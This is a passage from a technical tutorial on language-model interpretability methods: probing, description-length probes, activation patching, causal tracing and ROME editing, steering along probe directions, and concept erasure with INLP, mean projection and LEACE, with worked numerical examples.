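If a model gives different sentences different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentences do. Heinzerling and Inui made the same point informally about birth years. The proof uses nothing else about the model, so it covers any untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. It also implies that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, since a weaker one only underestimates the information. With perfect probes, the results would describe language rather than the model.

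The usual reply is that probing measures how accessible the information is. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but only someone with the key can read it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this reading and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but don't attempt one. Accessibility matters because the model's later layers have limited means of reading an activation. An attention head starts by multiplying it by a matrix, so a head could in principle read whatever a linear probe can. Under this narrower claim, a linear probe's success is evidence about the form in which an activation holds the birth year. Researchers still need comparisons with untrained models and text to show that the model put it in that form.

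### Description length

Voita and Titov measure accessibility by the effort a probe needs. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to him in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, where a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

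L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and the sum runs over the later examples, each predicted by a probe that has seen only earlier blocks.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 yes/no labels and the first 100 take one bit each to encode. If a probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 from then on, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each and the total is 237 bits. If a second probe gives the right label a probability of only 0.6 until it has seen 800 labels, and 0.9 after that, its total is 646 bits. The second probe ends up as good as the first but needs far more examples to get there.

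In a second version of the method, Alice also sends the probe's weights, and a simpler probe takes fewer bits to send. At ELMo's first layer, the description took 85 kilobits for real parts of speech and 470 for random tags, though the accuracies of ordinary probes were fairly close (97.5% and 91.9%). On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description was still longer, at 267 kilobits against 163. Voita and Titov repeated the word-vector comparison with ten probe settings. The random tags had higher accuracy in eight of them, but the real tags had a shorter description in all ten.

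A short description rules out bulk memorisation, and the probe's size doesn't need tuning. But labels also have short descriptions if they can be predicted from the words alone or correlate with a confounder, so the method doesn't replace the other baselines.

### A worked case: the value of numbers

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Know the Value of Numbers*, asked Llama 2 and Mistral 7B questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" The two numbers in each question had the same length, between 2 and 10 digits. They used ridge regression to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the activation at each layer, and R² was very high from the first layer onwards.

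To check that the probes weren't producing these values themselves, Zhu and colleagues also trained them to predict b at tokens before it appears, and to predict c, a random number as long as a and b that isn't in the prompt. They published the errors as heatmaps without printed values, but describe the errors for b before it appears as "extremely large" and similar to those for c. The error for b drops sharply once b has appeared. The probe, the activations and the range of possible values are the same for b and c, so neither the probe's capacity nor the length of the number explains the difference. The activations must contain information about b's particular digits.

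Controlling for length matters a great deal here. The next table shows how well simple formulas would predict the logarithm. These figures follow from how Zhu and colleagues built the dataset and don't appear in their study.

| What the formula uses | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses the average) | about 74 | 0 |
| Number of digits | about 0.72 | 0.990 |
| Number of digits and first digit | about 0.017 | 0.9998 |

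A probe that detects only length would thus have an R² of 0.99, but its estimates would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.8. The first layer's probe seems close to this, because its predictions for numbers of the same length bunched together. The last row shows a larger gap in the evidence. In Llama 2 every digit is a token, so a regression on the text could reach an R² of 0.9998 from two simple features. Beating c shows that the activations carry b's digits, but not that the model has combined them into a quantity. Zhu and colleagues report no text baseline or untrained model that would help decide whether it has. Their training and test numbers also overlap slightly. There are only 90 two-digit numbers and about 800 training problems that use them, so almost every two-digit test number also occurs in training.

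The share of predictions within 1% of the true number is a harder test. The formula with length and first digit would score about 11%, and the study's probes stayed below 50% at every layer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models' encoding may be imprecise or not quite linear. Later work favours the idea that it is not quite linear, at least for the vectors that models assign to number tokens. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered values from these vectors with high accuracy. *Language models learn universal representations of numbers* finds that different model families encode numbers in nearly the same wave patterns, and that a probe must account for these patterns to measure the encoding's precision.

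None of these controls tests whether the model uses the value. Zhu and colleagues could decode *a* at every token after it, but replacing the activations at the ordinary words in between had almost no effect on the sum.

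## Finding where a value is used by copying activations between runs

Researchers can turn tests like those of Zhu and colleagues into a systematic search by repeating activation patching site by site and recording which copies change the answer.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

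1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records how strongly it favours Rome over Paris.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one site with the saved one. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

If patching moves the model's answer towards Paris, the site carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks and that the answer depends on. The landmarks' names should have the same number of tokens, so that each site in one run has a counterpart in the other.

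The usual measure of the effect starts from logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised logit difference is

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean preference. Some invented logits show how it behaves:

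| Run | Paris | Rome | LD | NLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 12 | −4 | 0 |
| Patched at the landmark's last token | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Patched at "is" | 8.5 | 11.5 | −3 | 0.1 |
| Patched at a head that favours all cities | 11 | 15 | −4 | 0 |

For the third row, the calculation is (4 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.8. The last patch raises both cities' logits equally, so it scores 0, although it would make "Paris" more probable relative to words that aren't cities. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because components that do this don't affect it.

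Many experiments instead measure the probability of the right answer, which makes strong effects stand out more. If Paris and Rome were the only options, a patch that raised the logit difference from −4 to −2 (an NLD of 0.2) would raise the probability of Paris from 0.02 to 0.12, while one that raised the logit difference to 1 (an NLD of 0.5) would raise the probability to 0.73. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda describe one such attention head in GPT-2 small, which went undetected because the corrupted run already gave the right answer a probability of only 0.03, leaving almost no room for it to fall.

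### What the corrupted prompt changes

A patch can detect only information that differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the sites that process the landmark and recall its city. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the sites that encode the language. A component that treats all landmarks alike won't show up in the first comparison, even if the model can't answer without it.

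Instead of writing a second prompt, a researcher can add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. This works for any sentence, but it can damage more than the information being studied. Zhang and Nanda tested how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads at the last token attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.58, and copy the name. When a matched prompt swapped the names' roles, these heads attended to the other name in the same way. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that normally guide them recovered all of the preference for the right name with the matched prompt (an NLD of 1.04), but only half with noise (0.49).

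Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, saw something similar when Gemma 2 2B had to pick which of two statements was illogical. Replacing words swapped the probabilities of the two answers, while adding noise made them about equal, which suggests that the model could no longer do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is even slightly weaker than usual.

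### Restoring or disrupting

The Eiffel Tower example copies clean activations into a corrupted run to see which of them restore the answer. One can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run to see which of them disrupt it. (Researchers often call these denoising and noising, although neither requires random noise.) Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two procedures can find different components. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer:

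| How C works | Restoring one component at a time finds | Disrupting one component at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs only one of A and B | A, B and C | C |

If C needs both A and B, restoring only A has no effect because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, disrupting only A has no effect because B still works.

Their invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows how the choice between restoring and disrupting activations can change where a computation appears to be. An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. Someone who only tried restoring would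 place the whole computation in the neuron, but disrupting activations would also reveal the head's role.

### Residual stream, single blocks and windows

A patch on the residual stream replaces everything that earlier layers have added at a site, whereas a patch on a block's output replaces only what that block adds. Suppose a landmark has a one-token name, the MLP block in layer 5 adds its city at that token, and attention copies the city to the end of the prompt in layer 20. Restoring the residual stream at the name would recover the correct answer at any layer before 20, including those before layer 5, where the patch gives the MLP block the right name. Restoring MLP outputs one at a time would recover it only at layer 5. Patching the residual stream therefore shows how late in the model the answer still depends on that token, and patching single blocks shows where the model adds the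 information.

Path patching is even narrower because it lets a change at one component reach only one chosen later component. This can show whether the first component affects the answer directly or through the second. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, then moving to finer patches.

When single blocks have little effect, researchers often patch several neighbouring layers together, which tends to produce a clearer peak. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as those from summing the effects of patching the same layers separately. The patched layers may do something together that none of them does alone, or the window may stop corrupted information from entering between them. Either way, a peak for the window centred on layer 15 is evidence about the whole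 window, and layer 15 may not matter much by itself.

### Causal tracing and stored facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) faced most of these choices in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the best-known use of patching. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. In their method, causal tracing, they added noise to the subject's tokens, restored clean activations and measured the probability of the right answer.

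Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer and token recovered up to 8.7 of those points, with the peak at layer 15 on the subject's last token. Patches near the end of the prompt also recovered some of the probability in the last layers, as expected just before the model answers. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6.

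Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, but restoring higher layers still worked. When they held the attention outputs fixed instead, this difference between layers did not appear. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers supply the subject's properties before attention copies them to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues later described a similar process.

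The location is less sharp with other methods. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts, under which it hardly stood out. (Noise doesn't always sharpen the peak, as some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J showed the reverse.) They also compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at the tokens in the middle of its name:

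| Corruption | Ratio, measured by probability | Ratio, measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Matched prompt | 4.33 | 1.22 |

A ratio above 1 means the last token has more effect. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have more effect, so even the finding about the last token depends partly on the measure.

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing weights. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that returns the value Wk when it receives the key k. The key is the vector inside the block at the subject's last token. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first searches for a value v* that leads to this answer, then replaces W with

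W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. The matrix C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to limit the change for other subjects. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### Editing a fact somewhere else

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the success of these edits shows that the facts were in the edited layer. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one through the MLP layers, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. Many of the facts traced to layers outside the range that researchers usually edit.

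Tracing effects were a poor guide to where to edit a fact. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of an edit there was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments the layer explained much less of the variance, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Tracing was most strongly related to edit success when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task designed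 to resemble causal tracing.

They propose that a fact builds up over several layers, and that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. Editing layer 6 could then make the model answer "Paris" even though layer 15 still adds "Seattle". Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, writing a new fact into one of those layers doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

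People who ask where a fact is located may mean the activations that carry it during a run, the weights that produce those activations, or weights that can be edited to change the answer. Causal tracing measures the effect of activations and suggests which blocks supply the fact, but Hase and colleagues' results show that it gives almost no help in choosing the best MLP layer to edit. They still consider tracing informative about the activations, and they don't dispute the focus on MLP blocks or the subject's last token.

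*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) went further with a different behaviour, truthful answering in Alpaca-7B. The researchers used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and adding simple steering vectors to those heads worked far better than adding them to random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as the same training applied throughout the attention layers. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe score. The selected heads had done better in the steering experiment apparently because the simple vectors suited them better. An optimised edit can produce the behaviour from many places, whether or not the unedited model uses them. Patching leaves less freedom,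 because the copied activation comes from a real run.

Researchers still build editing methods on tracing. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports tracing experiments on 100 entities in which disabling MLP blocks reduced the effect more than disabling attention did. It concludes that MLP blocks store most facts about entities, and its method edits the facts there. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research concerns simple facts because they are the easiest to test, so it remains open whether other things a model learns are localised in the same way. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed for directly measuring how precisely unlearning methods, which deliberately remove learned information, locate their targets.

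### Values that come from the prompt

When a value comes from the prompt, the model has to bind it to the right entity. In the prompt "The key is in the blue drawer and the letter is in the red drawer. The key is in the", the activation at the last token in some middle layer might already contain the colour, or it might contain only a pointer to the key's drawer, which a later layer uses to fetch the colour. Patching can distinguish these possibilities if they predict different answers. The researcher copies that activation into a run on "The key is in the green drawer and the letter is in the yellow drawer. The letter is in the". If the activation contains the colour, the model should answer "blue", and if it contains a pointer, the model should answer "green". If the answer stays "yellow", nothing at that site determines it. Repeating the patch at each layer would show whether the activation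 changes from containing a pointer to containing the colour.

The binding can also change during the text, as when someone moves the key. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models to give the order of three or five objects after a series of rearrangements. They changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original activations from the start up to some token, one layer at a time. This shows how far along the sequence the relevant information has moved by each layer.

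In both of the mechanisms the researchers identified, the models combined neighbouring moves, then combined the results, so the number of moves covered by an activation doubled with each layer. The researchers found no evidence that the models applied the moves one after another, as a person would. In an idealised sequence of eight moves, the second token holds the combined effect of moves 1 and 2 after the first layer, the fourth token holds that of moves 1 to 4 after the second layer, and the eighth token holds that of all eight after the third. A researcher who changes the first move must therefore restore activations up to the second, fourth or eighth token, depending on the layer. After the first layer, the eighth token holds only the combined effect of moves 7 and 8, so a researcher who looked there for the current order of the objects would not find it, even though the model is on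 its way to computing it.

In the second mechanism, the models also computed early on whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. Probing and patching gave consistent results for both mechanisms. Which mechanism a model learned could depend only on the order of its training data, so a location found in one model may not carry over to another with the same architecture. Li and colleagues caution that matching patterns don't prove that a model runs the idealised algorithm. Their models were also trained specifically on this task.

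*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) directly compares probing and patching on rhyming couplets in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. When the first line ends in "fright", the model has to end the second with a word like "night". In the largest model of each family, linear probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break. This might mean that the model plans its rhyme there, before it starts the second line.

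To find out whether the models use that information, Ma and Rui replaced "fright" with "fear" in a second prompt, copied activations from that run into the original one, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". When they copied activations at the rhyme word itself, the rate peaked at 0.96 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.90 in Qwen3-32B. Two controls, a vector of zeros and an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather, gave rates near zero, with a 95% upper bound of at most 0.17. Both peaks come from this one pair of prompts; over five pairs, Qwen's peak was 0.74.

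Patching the line break had almost no effect in any model except Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the rate peaked at 0.63 in layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78), while patches on the rhyme word lost most of their effect around layer 30. This shift resembles how weekday information moved to the final token in Engels and colleagues' experiments. In the other models, even when the researchers replaced the line break's activations in all layers at once, at most 7% of completions took the new rhyme, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. So although the rhyme was decodable at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, those models kept taking it from the rhyme word.

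### How patching can mislead

A patch can have little effect on an important component because other components compensate. In the task with John and Mary, disabling the heads that copy the name causes backup heads to copy it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups make up for about 70% of the loss. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference and its backup adds 2.1 once the head is gone, the measured effect is only 0.9. The head may then rank below less important heads that have no backup.

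A value is harder to find when it passes through several components at once. Ma and Rui patched single attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, and none had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word, and patched the top ones together. Patching up to three heads had almost no effect, but patching five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. Path patching, which isolated the route from the rhyme word through those five heads, raised this to 57%, about 90% of what replacing the whole residual stream achieved. Random sets of heads had no effect. Testing only single heads could have suggested that attention doesn't carry the rhyme to the line break, and testing larger sets without a ranking would have meant trying a huge number of combinations.

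Patching can also put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Replacing activations with zeros is an extreme case. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for studying reward models, describes zeros as outside the model's normal range by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component's average output a slightly better replacement and generally prefer activations from a matched prompt. Even then, the patched run mixes activations from two prompts, with those from the Eiffel Tower prompt at one site and those from the Colosseum prompt at all the others.

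The problem grows when the two runs do different things. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* copied activations from written reasoning into a prompt that asked for the answer alone. An average of 17% of these activations led to the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of the successful activations came from reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer. Without written reasoning, Llama solved only 0.4% of the multistep arithmetic questions. The patches show that Llama's later layers can turn such an activation into a correct answer, but the model rarely seems to produce such an activation when it answers directly. Similarly, Ma and Rui leave open whether the rhyme at the line break in Gemma-3-27B influences the second line when no experimenter has inserted it.

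## Changing a value along the direction a probe has found

Copying Darwin's whole activation into the Popper run transfers his birth year along with everything else the activation encodes about him. To test the year alone, a researcher changes the activation only along one direction u, such as a probe's direction.

### Four interventions

In the table, h is the activation, u · h is its component along u, and h_s is the activation at the same site on another input, called the source.

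| Intervention | New activation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + αu, with a chosen strength α | Can this direction move the output? |
| Interchange along a direction | h + (u · h_s − u · h)u | Does the output follow the component's value on the source? |
| Erasure by projection | h − (u · h)u | Does the model need the information along u? |
| DAS (Distributed Alignment Search) | the interchange formula, with u learned from its results | Does any direction at this site change the answer as intended? |

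Suppose that Popper's component is 3, Darwin's is −1, and the average over all people is 2. An interchange with Darwin moves Popper's activation by −4 along u. If the model uses the direction, its answer should move towards 1809, Darwin's birth year. Steering allows any α, including one that puts the component at 50, where no real person's activation lies. Erasure sets the component to 0, which lies between Darwin's and Popper's, so the model might then give everyone a nineteenth-century birth year. Setting the component to its average, 2, removes the same information with less disturbance.

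Erasure and steering can give different results. If a model stores two redundant copies of the year, erasing one may not change the answer, even though pushing the activations along that copy's direction still changes it.

### Steering a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui found their directions with partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions along which the activations vary most closely with the target. They fitted it to 1,000 well-known people and the birth years that Llama 2 13B gave for them. Seven directions were enough for an R² of 0.91.

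They then edited the activations of 100 other people, one direction at a time, with 80 values of α that spanned the range of components in the training data. Each edit covered five layers, centred 30% of the way through the model, and up to four tokens around the end of the name. The wide window was meant to stop later layers from repairing the change. Here are Llama's answers for Popper, with α scaled to run from −1 to 1:

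| α | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth direction | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 1968 | 2012 |
| First direction | 1815 | 1619 | 1887 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1932 | 1941 | 1941 |

Along the fifth direction, the model's answer for Popper's birth year almost always rises with α (a rank correlation of 0.98), but it moves in jumps and ends eighteen years after his death. The answer changes less regularly along the first direction, which correlates best with birth year. Answers for population change even more erratically. A push along the first population direction changed the answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 inhabitants to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that such jumps occur partly because some numbers are especially common in the training data.

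Their results for other properties show how little the quality of a probe says about the effect of an edit:

| Property | R² of the probe | Rank correlation of α with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Population | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 0.55 |

Elevation was by far the hardest of these to decode, yet its answers followed the edits most consistently. (Longitude is at a disadvantage because it wraps around at 180 degrees.)

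The edits also changed answers to questions about other properties. Pushing along a birth-year direction shifted the stated year of death, with a rank correlation of 0.68. That may be legitimate, since people born later tend to die later. But side effects were also common among unrelated properties. In Llama 2 13B, the correlation averaged 0.85 for the property an edit targeted and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53, so that model's "birth year" direction may be little more than a direction for larger numbers. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model uses one such direction for many properties, and that the larger model also has more specific ones.

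The experiment shows that edits along these directions can move the answer the right way, but not whether they move it by the right amount, because rank correlation measures only order. Heinzerling and Inui checked their probes against shuffled labels but report no edits along random directions. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce later years when the edit goes one way and earlier years when it goes the other, across a hundred people. But without random edits for comparison, it's hard to say how many of the side effects would follow from any edit of this size.

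### Erasing a value

Projecting out a probe's direction stops that probe from working, but a newly trained one may still succeed. Suppose two classes of activations have averages that differ by 2 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Within each class, the noise is normally distributed, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. This probe has an AUROC of 0.99. After a researcher projects out its direction, a new probe still reaches 0.75, because part of the difference between the averages remains.

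Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in *Null It Out* (2020), deals with this by repetition. It trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains another on what is left, and continues until no probe beats always guessing the commonest label. For a yes/no label the result is

h′ = P_m … P₂P₁h, where P_i = I − u_i u_iᵀ

and u_i is the direction of the i-th probe. With more than two classes, each round removes up to one direction per class.

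In the two-coordinate example, projecting out the difference between the class means instead would have been enough. This removes the first coordinate and leaves the second, which has the same distribution in both classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this method, called mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). When they removed gender from word vectors, one projection hid it from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

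Belrose and colleagues explained why in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023). They proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each output with its class's average output can't increase a convex loss. If the class averages coincide, this replacement gives every example the same prediction, so a constant does at least as well.

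Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label after this rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no label, if the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, the formula reduces to

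h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · δ)] δ, where δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and w = Σ⁻¹δ

LEACE thus uses the linear discriminant to measure how much to remove, and removes it along the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, if each coordinate is measured from its average, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.8 times the second. If the classes are equally common, the mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for mean projection.

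For a numerical value such as a birth year, δ becomes the vector of covariances between the year and each number in the activation, and w becomes the least-squares weights. The guarantee then covers only least-squares regression. After erasure, such a regression can do no better than guessing the average year.

Even for yes/no labels, the guarantee is limited. Classes with the same average may differ in spread, which a non-linear probe can detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also still have an AUROC above chance. If every negative example scores 0, while three quarters of the positives score 1 and the rest score −3, both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 0.75. A researcher who reports AUROC before an erasure should therefore check it again afterwards.

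### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether a model's predictions depend on the information a probe can detect. They studied BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They used INLP to erase one grammatical property at a time from BERT's last layer, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

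Erasing many directions can damage a model whatever those directions encode, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions. If that lowers accuracy as much as erasing the property does, the drop is not evidence that the model needs the property. In the experiment below, BERT started at 94% accuracy because it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
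|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet erasing this information made word prediction very slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with importance. With six points, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so this result can't establish that there is no relationship. But the two phrase properties are clear cases of information that a probe can read and that BERT doesn't need at that layer. Elazar and colleagues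 suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers.

When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, erasing one property, grammatical relations, reduced word accuracy no more than erasing random directions did. Both reduced it from 57.0% to 4.7%.

In another control, the researchers gave the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output step. If the erasure had removed only the property, this should have restored accuracy. When the words were visible, accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP must have removed other useful information when it erased grammatical relations.

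The large numbers of removed directions are a weakness of the original study, since BERT's activations have just 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with more economical methods:

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
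|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Grammatical relation | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| Part of speech, fine | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Part of speech, coarse | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases, while with LEACE, removing the property always did more harm. The original conclusion that BERT needs this information still holds, but the effects are far smaller. Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by about 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with INLP. Mean projection gave intermediate figures and also passed the random-direction control every time.

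The choice of erasure method also affects which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17, so the LEACE result is easier to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

Later layers can also recover a property after an erasure. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from BERT's first seven layers, one at a time, with the words visible, and probe accuracy in later layers returned to within 6 to 13 points of its usual level. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE at every layer, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones had already changed. Erasing parts of speech this way raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random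 erasures left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between dimensions raised it to 3.24, which on its own would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

Changing a value inside a model may barely affect its answers, even when the model uses that information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* took a direction from pairs of prompts that swap cause and effect, and projected it out of a late layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. For 30 such pairs, this reduced the difference between the model's next-token predictions by 96.3%. But changing the component along the same direction shifted the accuracy of the model's yes-or-no answers by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of the model's 42 wrong answers.

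These results are compatible. The erasure made the predictions for two prompts more alike, which can happen without the answer changing from yes to no, and the correct answer may depend on several components at once. The samples are also small, and the study reports the failed push as a failure to detect an effect at this sample size and strength of push.

### Learning the direction from interchanges

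Whereas a probe learns its direction from labels, DAS, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), chooses the direction by its effect. The researcher takes many pairs of inputs, performs the interchange and adjusts u to minimise

−Σ log p(y* | h + (u · h_s − u · h)u)

where y* is the answer the model should give if only the value had come from the source. For Popper with Darwin as the source, y* is 1809. The model's weights stay fixed. The method extends from one direction to several by learning a rotation of the activation space and interchanging some of the rotated coordinates.

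Optimising for the effect carries a risk. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that a learned direction can change the output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a tiny network that copies a number x to its output. Its activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third:

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = 2 · 0 + x = x

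Only the third coordinate carries x to the output. The first also contains x but is disconnected from the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0, or dormant. Now take the direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and interchange it with an input x′. This moves both of the first two coordinates by (x′ − x)/2, so that

output = 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

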